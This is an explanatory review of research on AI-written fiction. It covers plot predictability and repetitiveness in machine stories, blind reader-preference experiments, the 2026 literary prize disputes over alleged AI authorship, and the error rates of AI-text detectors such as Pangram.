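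Some of the contrasts may also come from how the team made the prompts. Gemini was told to convey each story's "essence / theme / style", so the prompts often revealed the theme. One was for a story about the bone expert Temperance Brennan and a police case that ends up "forever altering her perspective on the living and the dead". A model that writes about inner change and states the theme is following the prompt, which the original author never saw.

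Length is another problem because the human stories averaged about 6,400 words, while those by Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi averaged only about 3,000, which leaves less room for subplots and flashbacks. The program did just as well on a sample of human and machine stories of similar length, so length doesn't explain the overall result, but it may still exaggerate the differences in individual rows of the table.

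The comparison is also unfair because it sets edited, published human stories against machine first drafts. It would be just as unfair for counting contradictions. Researchers could instead pay writers to produce a first draft from the same 120 words.

The habits also change when a model receives specific instructions. In *CraftAlign*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a program that chooses up to five of the 304 answers to change, such as how late a secret comes out, and prompts a model to rewrite the whole story accordingly. Eight readers then saw five versions of each of 20 stories and chose the two that most resembled human writing. They chose the human original 74% of the time, the guided rewrite 46%, a rewrite with only general instructions 31% and the unrevised machine story 24%, where random choice would give each version 40%. The readers judged how human the stories seemed, so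 the result doesn't show that the rewrites were better.

### What does fiction demand?

In *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?*, Elkins (2026) offers an explanation of why fiction might be hard for a model, based on what stories require of a writer. Elkins, a literary scholar at Kenyon College, thinks current models have trouble with three things.

The first is a kind of plot logic that she calls narrative causation. Events should surprise readers when they happen but seem inevitable in hindsight. At the start of *Pride and Prejudice*, Elizabeth Bennet finds Mr Darcy arrogant, and he calls her "tolerable; but not handsome enough to tempt me", so a marriage looks improbable. Then a letter from Darcy shows Elizabeth that she has misjudged both him and the charming Mr Wickham. The letter is a shock, but Jane Austen had already planted the clues in Wickham's evasiveness and Darcy's steady conduct.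 Even a reader who knows from the first page that the couple will marry can't foresee how it will happen.

A model writing *Pride and Prejudice* from beginning to end would have to include Wickham's evasions long before it wrote the letter from Darcy that explains them. Models can plan a rhyme a line or two ahead, but a clue in a novel may come many chapters before its explanation.

The second difficulty is that later events change the meaning of earlier details. In a murder mystery, the killer may first appear as a casual guest at a dinner party. After the murder, the same sentences become evidence of motive or opportunity. The writer has to make such details look unimportant at first, so little in the text marks them as worth coming back to.

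The third is emotion, which a writer has to shape in the word, the sentence, the scene and the whole story at once. A climax depends partly on word choice and rhythm in the pages leading up to it. Elkins has studied emotion across whole stories with software that scores each passage as positive or negative and smooths the scores into a curve. She finds such curves even in novels with very little plot, such as Virginia Woolf's.

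### Testing the account

Surprise is the easiest of these demands to measure. Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, stopped each story after every sentence, from a tenth of the way through, and had a language model write 100 possible endings. A second model judged how many matched what really happened. The score at each point is the share of wrong guesses:

score = endings that do not match / 100

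A score of 0.85 means 85 of the 100 guesses are wrong, so the ending is still hard to predict. The table gives averages for the whole story and for its last fifth. "With a plan" means the model first analyzed the structure of a professional story, then planned what its own story would reveal or withhold in each part.

| Stories | Whole story | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 0.765 | 0.607 |
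| Amateur, curated collection | 0.693 | 0.311 |
| Amateur, uncurated website | 0.656 | 0.375 |
| Ten leading models | 0.630 | 0.215 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.606 | 0.137 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a plan | 0.749 | 0.340 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.694 | 0.329 |
| GPT-5.2 with a plan | 0.740 | 0.443 |

The endings of the machine stories were predictable much earlier than those of *The New Yorker*'s stories. But GPT-5.2's stories were about as unpredictable as the amateurs' when it wrote without a plan, and less predictable than theirs when it wrote with one. The large gap is therefore between professional literary fiction and everything else. If a study had used only *New Yorker* stories as the human comparison, this would have looked like a gap between people and machines.

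The guesser was a language model from the Qwen family. If models tend to produce similar plots, Qwen may guess the ending of a Claude story correctly just because it would have written the same one. Five expert readers tended to find more tension in stories with higher scores, but they rated only six stories, too few to rule out chance.

The test also covers only half of narrative causation, because it doesn't measure whether an ending seems inevitable in hindsight. An ending unconnected to anything earlier in the story would score very well.

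There is less evidence on details that change meaning. StoryScope rates how far a revelation makes the reader reinterpret earlier scenes, on a scale from 1 to 5. Human stories averaged 3.28 and machine stories 2.95, a modest difference in the direction Elkins would predict. *Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation* (Yun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often plant a detail and never use it. The paper's system tracks planted details, much like Wan and Chen's list of open promises, but also records the event that should bring each one back. It was considerably better than ordinary prompting at delivering the promised payoff.

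Elkins cites a 2024 study in which Tian and colleagues found that machine stories were uniformly positive and had less tension than human ones. Adding explicit guidance about the story's structure and emotional course improved the results by more than 40%. Tian and colleagues did not test whether words, sentences and scenes have to work together in the way Elkins describes.

Elkins warns against reading too much into such failures. In her laboratory's work on complete novels, the same model wrote very different fiction depending on how the researchers accessed it, what they asked for and how they organised the work. Her early experiments, which included fine-tuning on single authors, also produced livelier short passages than the generic requests in many later studies. An apparent limit of a model may therefore come from how researchers used it.

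The results with planning support her account, but they also suggest that it applies mainly to stories written in one pass. An outline can set the ending before the model writes the clues, and revision allows the model to go back and add one. Wan and Chen's novel-writing system could correct earlier chapters, although they used this to repair facts. It is still unclear whether a similar system could plant a convincing Wickham.

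### The same story many times

A reader who sees one machine story can't tell whether its ideas are original, because the model may be giving other readers the same ones. In Franz Kafka's short story "Give It Up", a man lost in a strange town asks a policeman the way, and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns his back. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 continue the story 100 times from the man's question. None of the continuations resembled Kafka's ending, but many resembled each other. In 50 the policeman sends the man to the second street on the left, in 18 he sends him to the second on the right, and 16 mention a bakery.

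The team then used GPT-4 and Llama 3 to score how unusual each plot element was in 100 stories. If a share *p* of the alternative continuations repeats an element, it scores −log *p*, and the team averaged this score over continuations that start at different points. An element that half of the continuations repeat scores 0.7, and one that appears in one in a hundred scores 4.6. Elements of the machine stories recurred often, sometimes even in the other model's stories, while the models rarely reproduced elements of the human stories.

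This comparison is biased against the machines, because a model is more likely to repeat itself than to repeat another writer. Also, nobody asked 100 people to finish Kafka's story, and many of them would probably have had the policeman give directions.

Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, collected a much larger set from one small model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. They asked for a "1500 word potential" story from each of 236 countries, 50 times per country, for a total of 11,800 stories. They found the same plot for nearly every country, in which someone lives in or returns to a small town, meets a minor problem and solves it by reviving a tradition and organising a community event. In a story for Ghana, young people absorbed in their smartphones have forgotten the old ways, so the protagonist holds a festival and teaches them the dances. Norwegian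 heroines meet forest spirits first, but most then rally the village too.

The researchers read stories from a few countries closely and sampled others, so "nearly everywhere" is their judgement rather than a count. They had no human stories for comparison, and a request for a "Norwegian story" practically invites tradition and scenery. They say simple prompts are a poor way to get good stories, but they wanted to see what the model does without guidance.

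*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) gave newer models even less guidance, with prompts such as "Write a story". Small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI wrote a total of 20,000 stories. Of these, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words, which included "Elias", "Mara", "clockmaker" and "lighthouse". Half of all the stories had a lighthouse, and 56% of Claude's were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". The name Elias appeared about 900 times as often as in a collection of recent novels.

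The habit seems to come from post-training, the later stage when developers teach a model to answer requests in ways people prefer. The Allen Institute publishes its training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it. Fewer than 4% of the 78,958 stories used in post-training contained any of the 11 words, but the share rose from 3% in the first step to 11% in the last. Many of the other stories involved copyrighted characters or adult content. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training steers models away from such material and leaves the lighthouse keeper as a safe choice, but they haven't tested this.

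Their finding also weakens a stronger claim in *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), a study of Chinese genre fiction. The study found that human writers, even when following a standard plot, use a wider range of plot steps than models, and concluded that models cannot understand what those steps do. But a model could understand many kinds of story and still keep producing the one its training rewarded.

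*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) contains the best controlled comparison with people. The researchers collected human stories of 200 to 300 words, written in response to 44 prompts on a Reddit forum for amateur writers, and had ten models respond to the same prompts. Judges read one story and decided which of two others had the more similar plot. When the first story was by a model and the other two were by a person and a different model, human judges picked the model's story 91% of the time.

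More surprisingly, when a person had written the first story, the judges still picked the machine story over another person's 73% of the time. That figure comes from only 11 comparisons, but in thousands more, automated judges also picked the leading models' stories more often. This would make sense if those models write something close to the average human answer. In a set of points, the squared distance from a point to the centre is, on average, half the squared distance between two random points. A story near the average can therefore resemble everyone's somewhat, and a hundred such stories will closely resemble one another.

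The stories in StoryScope, which are about 20 times as long, show a similar pattern. Human stories were about a fifth further from the human average than a typical model's stories were from that model's average. The paper also reports that the human story was the most unusual of the six for 58% of prompts, compared with 17% expected by chance. That figure probably overstates the difference, since "unusual" meant far from other stories in a collection where five out of six came from machines. Both figures also compare thousands of authors with one model at a time. A single author who had to write 10,000 stories would repeat themselves too, but unlike that author, one model writes stories for millions of people.

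Thennal D K and Hatzel showed models the stories that those models and others had already written and told them to make new ones as different as possible, but the results were still much more alike than human stories. Raising the temperature, which makes a model choose less likely words more often, made a clear difference to only one of the small models they tried it on, a model at an early stage of post-training.

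*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) studied stories passed along chains of writers, each of whom revised the story. All-human chains produced much more varied stories than all-AI chains, but their stories were rated lower. From the same prompt, one human chain wrote about an AI that happily becomes conscious, and another wrote about scientists who fear that an AI will.

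## Do readers prefer machine prose when they do not know its source?

In several experiments, general readers compared short passages by machines and human writers without knowing which was which, and often preferred the machine's. In the largest, readers with professional training preferred the machine's passages only when the researchers had fine-tuned the model on a particular author's books. Readers can judge only the prose from passages this short.

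### Imitating fifty authors

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) chose a passage by each of 50 authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, and had people and models write new versions. The instructions contained 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of the passage. For Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie, the summary described a dinner party where Ifemelu, emboldened by white wine, talks frankly about being Black in America and dating a white man. People and models were asked to write that scene in up to 450 words, as Adichie might have written it.

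The human versions came from 28 writers at leading American MFA programmes, who earned $75 per excerpt and had no deadline. Three writers imitated each author. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, which produced 150 pairs, each with one human excerpt and one from a prompted model.

For 30 living authors, the team also fine-tuned GPT-4o:

1. They bought the author's complete works as e-books and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words.
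2. GPT-4o described what happens in each passage.
3. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4o to turn each description back into the author's own words.
4. They gave this copy the summary of the chosen passage, which they had kept out of the training, and it wrote a new version.

Each of the 30 fine-tuned models wrote one excerpt, and the team paired it with all three human versions, for 90 more pairs.

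The 28 writers then served as expert judges, but never of their own work. The other judges were 516 college-educated general readers recruited online. Judges saw two unlabeled excerpts at a time and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the real author's passage and chose the excerpt closer to it in style. The experts made 1,440 of the 10,920 judgments.

### What the readers chose

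The table shows how often readers chose the machine's excerpt. Agreement (kappa) is between readers in the same group who saw the same pair.

| Readers | Machine text | Question | Reported odds ratio | Machine chosen | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Prompted | Style | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 |
| Experts | Prompted | Quality | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
| General | Prompted | Style | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
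| General | Prompted | Quality | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Experts | Fine-tuned | Style | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 |
| Experts | Fine-tuned | Quality | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| General | Fine-tuned | Style | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |
| General | Fine-tuned | Quality | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

When the models were only prompted, the experts rejected their excerpts almost three times out of four. The general readers slightly preferred the machine's excerpts for quality, though this varied by model: they chose GPT-4o's 62% of the time, Claude's 60% and Gemini's 50%. After fine-tuning, both groups chose the machine's excerpts more often, and the increase was much larger for style than for quality.

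The kappa of 0.67 suggests that the experts' 58% for quality reflects pairs the machine clearly won and others it clearly lost, rather than pairs that were mostly hard to separate. It implies that all three experts picked the same excerpt in about three-quarters of the pairs, compared with about a quarter if they had chosen independently. The general readers agreed much less. Two of them judging the same pair would have made the same choice about 63% of the time, only slightly more than the 58% expected if their choices were unrelated. Their preference for the machine is therefore an average over people with very different tastes.

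### What an odds ratio of 8.16 means

The odds ratios in the table are easy to misread as odds of winning. If the machine wins 74 pairs out of 100 and loses 26, its odds of winning are 74/26, or about 2.85. A reader might mistake the ratio of 8.16 for such odds and conclude that the machine won about 89% of pairs. The paper's description of the result as "an 8-fold preference for AI" makes this mistake more likely.

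The ratio is larger because the analysis entered every judgment twice, once for each excerpt. In the first entry, the machine's excerpt won or lost, and its odds of winning were 2.85. In the second, the human excerpt won or lost, and its odds were 26/74, or 0.35. The reported ratio divides the first by the second, which gives about 8.1. Because one excerpt wins exactly when the other loses, the result is always the square of the ordinary odds. If *p* is the share of pairs that the machine wins,

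OR = (*p* / (1 − *p*))²

and therefore

*p* = √OR / (1 + √OR)

For the ratio of 8.16, the square root is 2.86, and 2.86 / 3.86 is 0.741, the probability that Chakrabarty and colleagues report. For the other three ratios for fine-tuned models, 16.65, 1.87 and 5.42, the formula gives 0.803, 0.578 and 0.699 or 0.700, and the reported probabilities are 0.803, 0.578 and 0.699. The formula is only approximate for prompted models, because each ratio combines three models, but its results are within a percentage point of the three models' average.

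The headline results are less dramatic after the conversion. The experts chose the fine-tuned excerpt 156 times and the human one 114 times, a smaller preference than the nearly two to one that readers might infer from an odds ratio of 1.87.

### How much do clichés explain?

Fine-tuning made the prose much harder for an AI detector to identify. Pangram, one of the leading detectors, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written but only one of the 30 fine-tuned ones.

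Chakrabarty and colleagues suspected that clichés gave the prompted excerpts away. A language model listed possible clichés in every excerpt, and two of the researchers kept only those that both considered genuine. They then calculated

cliché density = 100 × (words in clichés / all words)

A 400-word excerpt with four clichés of three words each, such as "my heart raced", has a cliché density of 3. Excerpts with more clichés tended to score higher on the detector (a correlation of 0.60), and the experts tended to reject prompted excerpts with high scores. But clichés accounted for only about 16% of the link between the detector's score and the experts' choices, so most of what put the experts off must have been something else.

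In the fine-tuned excerpts, clichés accounted for 1.3% of the link, which is indistinguishable from zero. The paper concludes that fine-tuning won readers over by removing such quirks. That may well be right, but the 1.3% figure is weak evidence for it, because there is hardly any link to explain when a detector gives nearly every excerpt a low score.

The experts' written comments give reasons for their choices. In a passage by Tony Tulathimutte, a man agonises over an email in which he comes out as gay, then receives little more than heart emojis in reply. A prompted model compared something in the scene to "an overcooked spaghetti noodle", and all three experts preferred the human version, complaining about overwrought imagery. The fine-tuned model described the replies as "a turbocharged Like button". All three experts preferred its version to the human one, and two praised the strength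 of its narrative voice.

However, the better-written passage was not always the closer imitation. On style, readers chose the fine-tuned model's imitation of Tulathimutte only 18% of the time, the lowest figure for any author, and its imitation of Roxane Gay 99% of the time. On quality, the rate at which they chose the machine's version ranged from 49% for Kazuo Ishiguro and Min Jin Lee to 93% for Cheryl Strayed. How much an author had published made no detectable difference.

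### How fair was the match?

The experiment compared machine prose with imitations by talented writers, few of whom would normally imitate another author for a living. The real author's passage served only as a reference for the style question, so the experiment doesn't show that readers prefer machine prose to Han Kang's.

The fine-tuned models also had advantages. They had trained on the author's complete works, while the human writers saw 20 excerpts. If a model left out part of the summary, the team had it try again. GPT-4o then corrected grammar, awkward phrasing and logical inconsistencies in the models' excerpts. An editor would have helped the human writers too, especially since judges had to consider, among other things, how smoothly the text read.

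Another weakness is that the thousands of judgments cover only 30 excerpts from fine-tuned models. The statistics account for each reader judging several pairs, but not for the chance that another 30 excerpts might have been better or worse. This hardly matters for the general readers, since the machine won most of the quality judgments for 28 of the 30 authors, and general readers made seven-eighths of those judgments. The experts' 58% is less certain, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to 64% even before allowing for the choice of excerpts.

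None of this would matter much to a publisher looking for cheap imitations. Training a model on an author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, while the MFA writers would have charged $25,000. But the $81 covers only raw text, not the work of turning 450-word pieces into a book.

Vauhini Vara, a novelist and Pulitzer finalist, has tried something similar with her own prose. In 2023 she complained that ChatGPT's voice was "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat". But Chakrabarty and colleagues report that in a 2025 *New Yorker* essay on fine-tuned imitations, even accomplished novelists had trouble telling the imitations from human writing, though this doesn't show which they preferred.

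### Eight stories about a demon

Public tests have drawn far more readers but had fewer controls. In *So ... is AI writing any good? .... PART 2!* (2025), the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on his blog, each written to the prompt "a demon". Lawrence, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron, who together have sold around 15 million books, wrote one each. ChatGPT 5 wrote the other four from very short instructions. When asked for something like a fantasy story in a modern setting and "a more literary style", it wrote about a demon in a plum-coloured suit asking a stranger to buy it a coffee.

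In the contest reported in Lawrence (2025), *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)*, readers guessed whether each story was written by AI and rated it from one to five stars. Most readers guessed right about three stories and wrong about three, and they split almost evenly on two. The AI stories had a higher average rating than the human ones, and an AI story came first. The human authors had done better overall in a similar contest against ChatGPT 4 two years earlier.

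About 3,000 people voted on the first story and 1,129 rated the last. That many votes make each story's rating fairly precise, but four machine stories are still a small sample. If the authors and ChatGPT were equally good at writing such stories, a machine story would still come first half the time.

The human stories may also have been poor examples. Thing of Things' *AIs can beat human fiction writers* argues that ChatGPT won mostly because the professionals' entries were very bad, perhaps because such short fiction needs different skills from a novel. Lawrence largely agrees that the skills differ. The four professionals usually write long series, and they wrote these pieces fairly quickly.

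Some readers found the machine stories easy to spot. One of them, who wrote *How I tell human and AI flash fiction apart*, got all eight right and felt confident throughout. About one person in 256 would get a perfect score by guessing. Testing this reader on a second set of stories would show whether the method works.

### The *New York Times* quiz

In March 2026 *The New York Times* published a quiz with five pairs of 50- to 75-word passages. Each pair contained a human passage and a version by Claude Opus 4.5, which was given the human passage and asked to "craft its own version using its own voice". More than 86,000 people took the quiz, and 54% preferred the AI text, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues, who cite the result in support of their own findings.

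The results for each pair, which *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* lists, are less favourable to the machine.

| Human passage | Chose the human | Chose Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Cormac McCarthy, *Blood Meridian* | 50% | 50% |
| Ursula K. Le Guin, *A Wizard of Earthsea* | 51% | 49% |
| Carl Sagan, *The Demon-Haunted World* | 35% | 65% |
| Hilary Mantel, *Wolf Hall* | 56% | 44% |
| Elizabeth Bishop, "The Fish" | 52% | 48% |

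Claude's average here is 51%, not 54%. The higher figure may count people who chose the machine in most of their five pairs, or the two sets of numbers may come from different days. Either way, Claude clearly won only against Sagan, whose passage is popular science. In the three fiction pairs, the human passages received an average of 52% of the votes. The quiz is therefore poor evidence that readers prefer machine fiction, though it suggests that many of them have no strong preference between a paragraph by McCarthy and one by Claude.

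Critics have objected to the human samples and to the length of the passages. Leddy (2026), in *AI or Humans?*, points out that Claude itself chose the human passages, that not all of them are especially good, and that any reader of modern American poetry would probably recognise one of them. FlowingData (2026), in *AI or human writing passages*, argues that such short passages don't need sustained coherence, and expects longer ones to favour human writers for now.

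A close reading in *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* finds a large gap in quality even at this length. Le Guin's passage, which warns that magic can upset the balance of the world, ends "To light a candle is to cast a shadow". A candle flame does cast shadows, and light and dark already stand for good and evil, so the image supports the warning without further explanation. Claude's version has healers who teach that "a fever brought down will rise again somewhere", but it never explains why, so the reader has to take the claim on trust. The criticism seems fair, but the voters split 51 to 49 on this pair, so either they didn't notice the difference or they didn't care about it.

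The newest model in these tests is Claude Opus 4.5, and the fine-tuning experiment used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Developers have since released much stronger models, although gains in mathematics or programming don't guarantee better prose.

### Did readers judge the prose or guess the author?

*What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* (Read) calls the *Times* quiz "a deeply defective experiment" and doubts that it measured preference. Most people want to prefer human writing. When they know that one of two passages is by a machine, they may first decide which one sounds like a chatbot and then choose the other. If they are wrong about what machine prose sounds like, they choose the machine's passage. Someone who takes McCarthy's odd phrasing for a computer's mistake would "prefer" Claude's passage without liking it any better.

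This may have happened in the *Times* quiz and in Lawrence's test, where everyone knew that machines were involved. It explains Chakrabarty and colleagues' results less convincingly, because their judges saw two excerpts with no mention of AI. The experts may have guessed what the study was about, since they had written half the material. But to produce these results, their suspicions would have had to count against the prompted excerpts and in favour of the fine-tuned ones.

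Read also notes that these quizzes resemble a step in post-training, in which people compare two answers to the same request and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones people preferred. This training could explain why general readers liked GPT-4o's prose without fine-tuning. It doesn't explain why they liked the fine-tuned versions even more, since those had moved away from the usual chatbot style towards that of a single author.

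### Excerpts without a plot

The most serious limit of the fine-tuning experiment as a test of storytelling is that neither the writers nor the models had to invent a story. The summary gave them the characters, the events and the way the scene ended, so the experiment did not test what plot a model would come up with on its own. Excerpts also could not show the missing subplots and predictable endings that Russell and colleagues and Sui and colleagues found in complete machine stories. The judges compared word choice, rhythm, imagery and narrative voice, and on those a fine-tuned model can match or beat trained writers over a page.

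Chakrabarty and colleagues defend the use of short excerpts by arguing that a longer work needs voice and quality on every page. That argument doesn't show that good pages are enough to make a good novel. They accept that models cannot yet balance coherence, theme and plot across thousands of words without help, but think it is "merely a matter of time" before models can.

Lawrence kept the stories short for a different reason. A test is informative only if its result is uncertain, so he chose 350 words, roughly the length at which he expected readers to start having trouble telling human stories from AI ones. He is sure that human writers would win every time with 20,000-word novellas, and describes an AI-written book that was tolerable page by page but awful as a whole. Nobody has run the novella test, and he doubts that he could find enough readers for it.

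Only one of these comparisons used complete stories of ordinary length, and it was very small. For *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (2026), Farrell gave three stories to 20 volunteers at a public library in Mortara, a small town in northern Italy. One was Alberto Moravia's "L'incosciente" (1,807 words), from a 1954 collection. ChatGPT-4o wrote the other two (1,626 and 1,331 words) from prompts designed to make it imitate the plot and style of Moravia's story. Farrell didn't tell the volunteers that AI was involved, though one guessed.

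The 18 volunteers who rated all three stories gave the machine's two stories averages of 7.33 and 7.42 out of 10, and Moravia's 6.83. This gap of about half a point could easily be chance, because there were so few readers and their scores for the same story varied widely. Moravia's story received 6 of the 22 first places, including ties, which is close to the 7 or so expected if readers liked all three equally. A single minor story also can't represent Moravia's work, let alone human fiction in general.

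The volunteers' comments address storytelling more directly than anything in the larger tests. The volunteers found the machine stories fluent and moving, but some complained of predictable plots, moralising and clichés. Some found Moravia's story slow or confusing, while others praised its humour and characters. One reader thought Moravia's story sounded like an English novelist, apparently Nick Hornby, but the machine stories reminded people of the Italian writers Cesare Pavese and Italo Calvino.

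## What have literary prize juries chosen?

Literary juries read complete stories, and many of their members are experienced writers. In 2026, critics alleged that AI had written winning stories in three English-language contests. The judges chose these stories for their quality, without looking for machine text, so each dispute resembles an unplanned artistic Turing test, but without confirmation of whether AI wrote the story. Two of the writers deny using AI, and the prizes' organisers cleared them. In the third dispute, no one had replied publicly by early July.

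### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

According to *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (Farook, 2026), more than 7,800 writers entered the 2026 prize for unpublished fiction, and at least seven people read each winning story. In May the literary magazine *Granta* published the five regional winning stories on its website. One was "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, about a man who tries and fails to kill his wife.

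Within days, the writer Nabeel Qureshi posted that ChatGPT had written the story, pointing to its many sentences of the form "not X, not Y, but Z". Another reader ran it through the AI detector Pangram, which labelled all of it AI-generated. The company behind Pangram then checked every regional winner since 2012, and its *AI is writing prize-winning fiction* reports strong signs of AI in three of the five winners from 2026 and one of the five from 2025. The Atlantic's *The 'Granta' AI Fiction Scandal Changes Everything* (2026) recounts that readers also mocked metaphors such as "her laugh is bright as zinc" and noticed that Nazir had praised AI on LinkedIn.

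*Granta* showed the story to the chatbot Claude, which answered that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human" but that two passages might be human work. The magazine's publisher, Rausing (2026), warned that such verdicts might reflect AI bias.

Nazir insists that the story is his own, according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026). The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, decided against using AI detectors because they are fallible and uploading unpublished work raises problems of consent (Farook, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, 2026). It instead interviewed all five winners and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. On 22 June it announced that it was satisfied none of them had used AI to write their stories. Nazir then won the overall prize, and the chair of judges, Louise Doughty, called his story "poetic and deeply moving"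 (Repeating Islands, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*, 2026). *Granta* had already ended its partnership with the foundation.

### Harper's Bazaar UK

In June a story called "Back and Forth", under the byline Kavyta Kay, won the short story contest of the British edition of *Harper's Bazaar*. It moves between Mauritius in 1999 and London in 2026. The novelist Ruth Ozeki, one of the six judges, praised its "two parallel worlds". Readers soon reported that Pangram had flagged the whole story as AI-generated. Harayda (2026), in *Letter from a Reader 7.7.26*, found it slick but schematic from its first line, "The tree knew before she did—and it waited."

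According to Harayda, none of the judges appeared to have commented on the allegation by 7 July. UnHerd (2026), in a hostile opinion piece, reported that the magazine hadn't issued a statement by 4 July. Neither article mentions a reply from the author or an investigation. The case against the story therefore consists of a detector's score and some critics' opinions of its style, with no evidence about how the author wrote it.

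### The Caine Prize

The Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the £10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing in October for "The Blue Fighter", a story about a father who quits his job and spends the family's money on exotic fish. Days later Vauhini Vara, the novelist who had experimented with fine-tuned imitations of her own prose, wrote in *The Atlantic* that the story seemed to be AI-generated. Pangram had flagged all of it except a quotation from another author's poem.

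The BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026) reports that Vara had also run the earlier Caine winners and a 2021 story by Kundizeza through Pangram, which classified them all as human-written. She thought the 2021 story was so different in tone from the new one that someone else might have written it. She also pointed to the new story's many metaphors and to sentences built like "Not with anger, but with the quiet resignation of someone who had known".

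Kundizeza replied that he wrote the story himself and that a writer's style can change a lot in five years. A poem about a father obsessed with fish tanks had inspired him, and he combined it with memories of his own father, an accountant who quit to grow tomatoes.

The organisers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that first published the story, and an independent forensic investigator analysed the metadata of his drafts. According to the Caine Prize's *Press* page, he produced four Word documents before submitting the story, with up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The review found no evidence that he had used generative AI, and the trustees confirmed the award on 11 November. *The Atlantic* stands by its decision to raise the question. It told NPR that this was in the public interest because Pangram had rated all 25 previous winners as fully human (*A Zimbabwean writer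 won a prestigious literary award*, 2026).

Drafts and time stamps are better evidence than style because they concern how a particular person wrote a particular story. They may still not reveal AI text that someone else added. Readers had criticised the horror novel *Shy Girl* for its AI-like prose, and its author said that an editor she hired for an earlier, self-published version had used AI. The publisher Hachette discontinued the British edition and cancelled the American one. If her account is right, an author can truthfully deny using AI even when a detector correctly flags the book.

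### How often are detectors wrong?

A detector estimates from the words alone whether a machine wrote a text, so its score does not prove authorship. It can flag a human text (a false positive) or miss a machine text (a false negative).

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, used 24 public datasets of fiction, essays, news, reviews and other writing. The newest version of Pangram flagged none of 9,687 human texts in English and caught about 97% of the fully machine-made ones. By a standard rule of thumb, the true rate of false flags could still be as high as 3/9,687, or about one in 3,200. One author works for Pangram.

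The strongest chatbots did about as well as Pangram, so Desai and colleagues think *Granta* was "just a few months early" in asking Claude. On 200 stories newer than the chatbots' training data, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the fiction in the main collection.

For books, *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) cites a false-positive rate of 0.04% and a false-negative rate of 0.14% for an earlier version of Pangram.

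These figures are hard to reconcile with the Commonwealth review. If the foundation is right, Pangram wrongly flagged three of five winners in one year, and its error rate on such stories must be far higher than in the tests. The public evidence doesn't show whether the error rate is that high or the review missed AI use.

How far a flag can be trusted depends heavily on how often the detector wrongly flags human stories of this kind. Suppose, hypothetically, that machines wrote 50 of 1,000 stories and a detector catches 97% of those, or about 48. If it wrongly flags one human story in 3,200, it will probably produce no false alarms among the other 950 stories, and a flag is almost always right. If it wrongly flags 5% of them, it produces about 48 false alarms, and a flag is right only about half the time. Even the lower rate could produce two or three false accusations in a contest with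 7,800 entries.

A detector that mistook African fiction in general for AI text should have flagged some of the earlier winners Vara checked. But stories written before chatbots existed are an easy test, because chatbots couldn't have influenced their authors. People who read AI prose every day may now be picking up its habits. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports a similar pattern in academic abstracts. Detectors flagged none from 2013 to 2015, but Pangram flagged 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025. Nobody knows how many of the recent flags are errors, since some of the researchers may have used AI.

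A clean score doesn't prove human authorship either. The same paper found that detectors recognised fewer than 4% of AI rewrites that software had disguised, and fine-tuned models can escape detection without any disguise. Pangram also judges only the prose. When people wrote stories in their own words from a model's ideas, it classed 96% as human, which is correct for the sentences but doesn't show who invented the plot.

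### Are detectors unfair to some writers?

AI detectors partly look for predictable wording. *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing* (2026) reports that academic writing in a second language reuses certain features often enough to become predictable, so a detector may mistake it for machine text.

The best-known evidence for this is a 2023 experiment described in Schnell's *Who Wrote This?* (2026). Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. After an AI system revised the essays, the average fell to 11.6%.

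That experiment predates Pangram. Pangram reports a false-positive rate of 0.032% on second-language English, compared with 0.01% in general, and considers the difference insignificant. The BBC cites a study from the Free University of Brussels in which Pangram and two other detectors made no errors on English written by non-native speakers. The study still recommends treating a flag only as a reason to investigate.

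This is a good answer to the 2023 result, but it doesn't fully cover the prize disputes. Literary fiction in Trinidadian or Zimbabwean English differs from a language learner's essay, and many Caribbean writers grew up speaking English. A direct test would use several hundred recent stories from these regions, with a record of how each was written.

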